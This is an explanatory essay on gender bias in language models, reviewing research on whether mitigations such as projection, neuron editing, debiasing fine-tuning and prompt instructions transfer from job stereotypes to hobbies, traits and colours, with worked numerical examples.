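Hobbies are different because some lead to jobs. A teenager who enjoys coding may go on to study computer science, so a chatbot that recommends coding mainly to boys could affect who later applies for programming jobs. A hiring test wouldn't detect this, because it starts with people who have already applied. The size of any such effect is unknown, but it would be the same kind of loss as the one in the objection.

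The harm also depends on how the person uses the text. ChatGPT's missing warnings about eating disorders had nothing to do with jobs, but a boy who doesn't recognise his symptoms may wait longer to seek help. Advice about health and activities therefore deserves testing alongside career advice, with much higher priority than details such as the colour of a dragon in a story.

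## Whether the same mitigations reduce all of them

Most tests of gender bias use jobs, so developers can easily check whether a mitigation works for nurses and carpenters, but they rarely learn whether it also works for hobbies such as knitting, traits such as gentleness or colours such as pink. A mitigation can change the prompt, the way the model picks words, its training or its internal calculations. Transfer is the effect a mitigation has on associations it was not designed to reduce.

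### One shared direction or many separate links

A language model represents text as lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. One hypothesis is that models store gender along a single direction. "Nurse", "knitting" and "pink" would then all shift the point the same way, and removing that direction to correct stereotypes about jobs would also correct those about hobbies and colours. The alternative is that models learn each association separately, with one link from "nurse" to "she" and an unrelated link from "knitting" to "she", so correcting the first would leave the second unchanged.

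Researchers can remove a direction by projection. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is" through a model, subtracted one internal state from the other, and looked for the main direction in which these differences varied. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is any internal state, the corrected state is:

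h − (h · v) v

In an invented two-dimensional example, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the state h after "nurse" is (5, 10). Then h · v is 11, and subtracting 11 times v from h leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along v. The same subtraction can be applied to the state after "knitting", but it helps only if the model's information linking knitting to gender lies along v.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used projection to reduce gender bias in word embeddings in 2016. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that much of the bias remained. According to Chand and colleagues' summary, the words no longer differed along the gender direction, but words with similar biases still clustered together. "Nurse" might be equally close to "he" and "she" and still be close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser". This is evidence against the bias lying along a single direction, but it doesn't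 establish that each word has a separate link to gender, because words in a cluster also have something in common.

Evidence from a newer kind of model supports a mixture. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* traces how Llama-7B, a 2023 model, completes "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". It identifies the neurons, the small units of calculation inside the model, that contributed most to producing "woman" or "man". Four of these neurons responded to both jobs, with opposite signs.

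| Neuron's layer | A positive value favours | After "guard" | After "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "woman" | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| 14 | "man" | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| 18 | "man" | 0.38 | −0.41 |
| 20 | "woman" | −0.03 | 1.09 |

The researchers then examined 1,000 sentences about jobs, traits, actions, hobbies and colours. The ten neurons that mattered most on average were among the top 300 for more than 60% of the sentences. The model has 483,328 neurons, so a random neuron would be in the top 300 for about 0.06% of sentences. When the researchers included more neurons, the overlap fell to about 30%, which suggests that many of the others are specific to certain words.

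The overlap probably makes gender stereotypes look more shared than they are. At least two of the ten neurons have little to do with gender. Switching off those two cut the model's arithmetic accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5%. Other shared neurons may carry the model's general skew towards male wording. In all five categories, the male version of a sentence was more predictable to Llama-7B in at least 80% of cases, so a neuron that simply makes "man" more likely would matter for almost every word.

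According to the researchers, a word such as "nurse" activates neurons in the lower layers, and the information then passes to deeper neurons that raise the probability of "woman". If words for hobbies and colours take a similar route, changing the deeper neurons should affect every category, while changing neurons in the lower layers might affect only some words.

### Decoding settings, an instruction and extra training

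Dong and colleagues tried three mitigations on four Llama 2 models in 2024. They evaluated the results with measures from the "My friend" probe, including GAS (the share of continuations with a gender word) and GLD (the gap between the female and male probabilities).

The first mitigation changed the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. These were the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and two limits on how many candidate words the model considers. These settings cannot change GLD, because the model computes its probabilities before the decoding rule picks a word. GAS changed unpredictably. On everyday sentences adapted from the STS-B collection, the best setting lowered it from 0.511 to 0.488 for Llama 2 13B-Chat, but for the basic 13B model even the best setting raised it from 0.417 to 0.492.

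Next, they put the instruction "Continue the sentence without gender mentions:" before each sentence. GAS fell for all four models on all five sets of sentences, but GLD rose in 6 of the 20 combinations of model and sentence set.

The third method, which they call Debias Tuning, trains a small add-on while leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. The training sentences came from the same two collections as the everyday test sentences and described a friend of unstated gender. Training minimises the sum of three penalties, or losses:

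- The distance loss is the divergence between the female and male probabilities.
- The gender probability loss is the total probability of all gender words.
- The difference loss is the GLD formula.

The table uses invented probabilities to show how the losses work together. It uses natural logarithms and treats "she" and "he" as the only gender words.

| "she" | "he" | Distance | Gender probability | Difference | Total |
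|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 0.077 | 0.450 | 0.778 | 1.305 |
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.778 | 0.831 |
| 22.5% | 22.5% | 0 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

The model gets a low total only when it rarely uses either pronoun and is equally likely to use each. Making both pronouns rarer barely lowers the total if one remains eight times as likely as the other.

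Dong and colleagues also repeated the training with one loss left out each time. These are the results for Llama 2 13B-Chat on the 364 STS-B sentences:

| Method | GAS | GLD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| Best decoding setting | 0.488 | 0.309 |
| Instruction | 0.027 | 0.379 |
| Debias Tuning | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| Tuning without the distance loss | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Tuning without the gender probability loss | 0.582 | 0.099 |
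| Tuning without the difference loss | 0.003 | 0.594 |

When trained without the gender probability loss, the model used gender words more often than before training, but its probabilities for the two genders were much more even. When trained without the difference loss, it almost never mentioned gender, but the imbalance between the two genders nearly doubled.

### Hiding an association and removing it

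The instruction hid the association without removing it. It reduced the number of continuations with a gender word from 186 to 10, so a user would probably conclude that it had worked, but the rise in GLD means that the probabilities of female and male words had become more unequal.

The divergence, which also depends on how likely gender words are, got slightly worse too, from −2.159 to −1.959. Gender words were therefore probably still plausible in some sentences. The researchers always took the most probable token, so a "he" ranked second never appeared in the text. With random sampling, some of those pronouns could appear again. The association could also reappear when the user asks for something that needs a gender, such as a name for the friend.

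Debias Tuning reduced both scores, which looks much more like removal. But two of its losses use nearly the same formulas as the measures used to judge it, at the same position in the text, so good scores on those measures were to be expected. A stronger test would ask the tuned model to name the friend or write a story about them, since gender can appear much later in the text.

Other research suggests that prompts leave job associations largely in place. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. For each of 40 jobs, they measured how much more often the model chose that job when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They compared the results from the models' raw probabilities with those from ordinary multiple-choice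 prompts, with and without worked examples. For every model, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94.

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias survived, but the biases may still have shrunk. If a model's scores for three jobs went from −40, 0 and 40 to −4, 0 and 4, the correlation would be 1 even though the bias had fallen by 90%. The average bias of Llama 3 70B similarly fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used prompts without examples. They also tested several prompts designed to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models and tasks.

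Hidden associations can also affect decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction in a model's internal state that represents how expert a user seems. They subtracted the model's average state after sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from its average state after sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". Pushing Gemma 2 2B along this direction raised the share of job applicants it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 24.8%.

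They conclude that demographic details can change a model's internal estimate of someone's expertise even when its answers look the same. Their evidence is weak for gender, though, because they found no significant differences between women and men in the main comparison. The experiment supports examining models' internals as well as their text, but it doesn't establish that these models internally rate women as less competent.

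### The effect on job, trait, hobby and colour prompts

Dong and colleagues also applied the mitigations to their 160 template prompts, 40 each for jobs, traits, hobbies and colours. They published only the combined results.

| Llama 2 model | GAS: original | GAS: instruction | GAS: tuning | GLD: original | GLD: instruction | GLD: tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.650 | 0.388 | 0.000 | 0.340 | 0.176 | 0.117 |
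| 7B-Chat | 0.900 | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.255 | 0.238 |
| 13B | 0.681 | 0.256 | 0.050 | 0.387 | 0.146 | 0.121 |
| 13B-Chat | 0.794 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.488 | 0.376 | 0.091 |

The instruction lowered GLD for all four models here, including 13B-Chat, so the increase on everyday sentences isn't a general effect of the instruction.

After tuning, three of the models had a combined score of zero, meaning they wrote no gender words in any of the 160 continuations about jobs, traits, hobbies and colours. The 13B model scored 0.050, which corresponds to eight continuations with gender words. Even if all eight were about hobbies, 80% of the hobby continuations would have no gender word.

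The GLD scores can't be separated in this way. An average of 0.091 could mean 0.091 in every category, or 0.364 for colours and zero for everything else. Tuning may therefore have balanced the probabilities for jobs but left a clear imbalance for colours.

The training sentences weren't selected for jobs, so the improvement carried over to prompts the method wasn't built around. But that isn't strong evidence for a shared gender direction, because a model could meet the training objective by learning not to follow "My friend" with a gendered pronoun, whatever the friend does or likes. In the published examples, the tuned 7B model often switches from the friend to the speaker. It continues "My friend is a computer programmer" with "and I'm a computer programmer", and "My friend is going to a wedding" with "and I'm going to a wedding". Switching to "I" would lower GAS for every category without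 changing what the model associates with women or men.

### Traits, skills and jobs in models that see pictures

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* reports separate results for traits, skills and jobs. The researchers applied five methods of reducing bias to five models. One was a written instruction, such as a reminder that people should not be judged by their gender or appearance. Prompt tuning adds 20 trained lists of numbers to the start of the prompt. Pruning deletes the parts of a model that contribute most to bias and least to general performance. The other two retrain the model, one in full and the other through a small add-on.

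The first three columns of numbers show the share of items with a significant gender difference. The last two show the change in score on MMBench and MME, two general tests of image understanding.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Jobs | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | | |
| Written instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
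| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
| Full retraining | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| Add-on retraining | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |

Every method reduced all three kinds of bias on average, but not equally. The written instruction cut the figure for jobs by about a quarter and the figure for traits by only 7%, so a developer who tested it on jobs alone would overestimate how much it helps with personality. Full retraining cut the figure for traits by 56% and the figure for jobs by 48%.

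The averages also include LLaVA-1.5-13B, which retraining made more biased even though it had been the least biased of the five models. InternVL2-8B, which had been the most biased, improved the most. Retraining halved its trait bias and almost eliminated its bias on skills and jobs.

The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and jobs and tested on the other half. The results show that a fix can work on words left out of training, but not that a fix trained only on jobs would work on traits, because the training included traits.

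The training target is another reason for doubt, because it pushed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 50% each for every question. Afterwards, the models spread their answers fairly evenly over "yes", "no" and "unsure". Answering almost at random would treat women and men alike on any topic, and it would also explain some of the lost accuracy. Training the models to choose "unsure" would have fitted the questions better, but the researchers decided against it because many models initially gave "unsure" a low probability.

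### Reversed sentences and edited neurons

Researchers often retrain models on counterfactual text, which swaps the usual genders. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* compares training models on 1,000 reversed sentences, such as "The nurse is a man" and "The guard is a woman", with switching off 50 neurons chosen in several ways. The paper's own method does not switch off neurons that are active at the start of every text, because those tend to support the model's general abilities. An older method chooses neurons only by their contribution to the gendered prediction.

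The table gives results for Llama-7B. The gender gap is the difference between the male and female versions of Winogender sentences, which are about jobs. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers on a reading test and a school science test.

| Method | Gender gap | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 63.5 | 70.7 |
| Their neuron editing | 0.81 | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Older neuron editing | 0.73 | 28.5 | 25.4 |
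| Reversed sentences | 0.63 | 55.5 | 62.6 |

Reversed sentences reduced the gap by about a third but made the model worse at reading and science. The researchers' own editing method reduced the gap by only 15% but did almost no damage to the model's performance.

A model can also appear fair because it is damaged. In Vicuna, a related model, switching off the 50 most active neurons reduced the gender gap from 1.16 to 0.13, by far the best result. But the model then scored only 50.2% on a two-choice test of everyday physics, about the same as guessing. A model that can't tell sensible sentences from nonsense will have no strong preference between a male and a female nurse either. Any claim that a fix transfers to hobbies should include a test that the model still works.

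The researchers chose the neurons and the training sentences from all five categories, then tested the results on other collections. They didn't publish separate results for traits, hobbies or colours. A direct test of transfer would use reversed sentences about jobs alone, such as "The nurse is a man", then check which pronouns the model uses for knitters and people who like pink.

### When reducing one bias makes another worse

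Chand and colleagues tested whether mitigation transfers between broader kinds of bias. They used StereoSet, which gives each opening sentence a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation. They applied four methods to ten models: projection at one layer, projection at five layers, a written instruction, and BiasEdit, which trains small networks to change some of the model's parameters. Each time, they targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and then measured all four kinds of bias.

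Their main score combines fairness with good sense:

Score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one. S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. A model with L at 90 and S at 60 scores 72. If a fix lowers S to 58 but also lowers L to 84, the score falls to about 70.6 even though the model is less biased, so "worse" in this study doesn't always mean more stereotyped.

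The mitigations significantly improved the score for the bias they targeted in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. They significantly worsened the scores for other biases in 31.5% of the 480 comparisons. When the mitigations targeted profession bias, the profession score fell by 3.16 points on average. Chand and colleagues think models store these concepts in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others.

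Projection did particularly badly. It reduced stereotyping on the targeted bias in only 35% of cases when applied at one layer and 42.5% when applied at five, compared with 72.5% for BiasEdit. Projection should have done much better if each bias lay along one direction. But the researchers may also have found the wrong directions, since they estimated them from a set of short contrasting phrases.

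Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. They trained models to give similar predictions for sentences that differ only in the person described, such as a sentence about a young woman who often appears in a hospital and the same sentence about a young man. The training covered only gender and race, but they tested five small English and French models on seven other kinds of bias, including religion, age and disability. Scores moved closer to the ideal of 50 in 26 of the 35 comparisons and further away in nine.

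The effects were hard to predict. BERT's score for religion fell from 71.4 to 43.8, much closer to the balanced score of 50, but its score for age rose from 55.2 to 63.2. The disability score improved in both smaller English models but rose from 62.1 to 77.3 in CamemBERT, a French model. The training may have produced some of the improvements by making weak preferences random, since choosing between two sentences at random also gives a score near 50.

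Neither study measures whether a fix for job stereotypes also affects stereotypes about hobbies. StereoSet's profession category covers stereotypes about people in various jobs, whether or not they involve gender, and its other categories are social groups. Jobs and hobbies may well be more closely linked than gender and religion, because both could affect whether a model chooses "he" or "she". Still, given the two studies' results, it is risky to assume that a fix for jobs will do no harm elsewhere.

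### Losing the gender a user has given

A mitigation can discard information that the model should use. If a user writes "My sister likes rock climbing, and", the next pronoun for the sister should be "she". A model that avoids all gender words might switch to "they", or start talking about itself.

Debias Tuning carries this risk because its gender probability loss penalises every "she" and "he" in training. None of the training sentences give the friend's gender, so training includes no case where either pronoun would be right. Dong and colleagues didn't test sentences that give a gender, and they say they didn't investigate harm from the methods.

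The mitigations that transfer best between stereotypes may also be the most likely to damage the model's handling of words that are gendered by definition. If "nurse", "knitting" and "my sister" all lead to "she" through the same deep neurons, switching those neurons off would correct the stereotypes about jobs and hobbies together, but it would also make the model less reliable at using "she" for a sister. An edit closer to the word "nurse" would interfere less with "sister" but would probably also do less to correct the stereotype about knitting. This prediction is based on how the neurons seem to work in Llama-7B, and a researcher could check it by testing all three kinds of sentence after each edit.

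Instructions can cause a related problem by leading the model off topic. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Search and Refinement*, examined short texts that other researchers put before a user's question to counteract stereotypes. One was "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist." When a user then asked what a credit card was, the model began to explain but went on to remark on Austin's unusual career.

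They also used multiple-choice questions in two versions, one in which the text contains the answer and one in which it doesn't. Some of the debiasing instructions increased bias, typically when the text contained the answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the instructions shift the model's attention from the content to gender. Their alternative uses a small model to write a different instruction for each question, and it reduced bias by at least half in the four models they tested with it.

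Testing both ambiguous and unambiguous text is important because a model's bias can differ greatly between them. In the WinoBias tests by Sivakumar and colleagues, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 48.7% when the pronoun could refer to either person, but 7.3% when the sentence made the answer clear. A good mitigation would greatly reduce the 48.7% without raising the 7.3%. For hobbies, the equivalent test would compare "My friend likes knitting" with "My brother likes knitting".

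### Overcorrection

A mitigation can also overcorrect a model's bias. In *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, an earlier version of the ten-model story study, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, for story openings about people in 100 occupations. Each model wrote 75 per occupation, and software classified the main character's name as female or male.

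Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 58 of the 100 occupations, and men did in only five. Even lawyers and computer programmers were mostly women.

Chen and colleagues suggest that companies may have overcorrected for the male bias of older text, but they also mention that the training data could contain many women in these roles. They didn't test either explanation. Comparing a model before and after its later training would be more informative. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022, since updated with newer models) made this comparison for five models and 40 jobs. Training to follow instructions tended to make the models choose women more often for jobs that mostly women do, but had no such clear effect for jobs that mostly men do. Later training can therefore increase the share of women, although this doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

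Chen and colleagues note that having more female lawyers in stories could challenge stereotypes, but could also create new ones or misrepresent the workforce. As in the later version of the study, the models still ranked jobs from most female to most male roughly as people do.

That can happen if a fix changes the results for every prompt equally. In this invented example, a company's fix makes "she" nine times as likely relative to "he" after every prompt:

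| Prompt | "she" to "he" before | "she" to "he" after | Share of "she" before | Share of "she" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 90% | 99% |
| Accountant | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Carpenter | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Likes knitting | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 90% | 99% |
| Likes weightlifting | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 10% | 50% |

Carpenters and weightlifters now look perfectly balanced, although the company may never have considered hobbies. A researcher who tested only weightlifting, fishing and other hobbies stereotyped as male would report that the fix for jobs had transferred. But the odds of "she" are still 81 times as high for nurses as for carpenters, and for knitters as for weightlifters. Testing knitting as well would reveal the mistake, because its share of "she" has moved further from balance.
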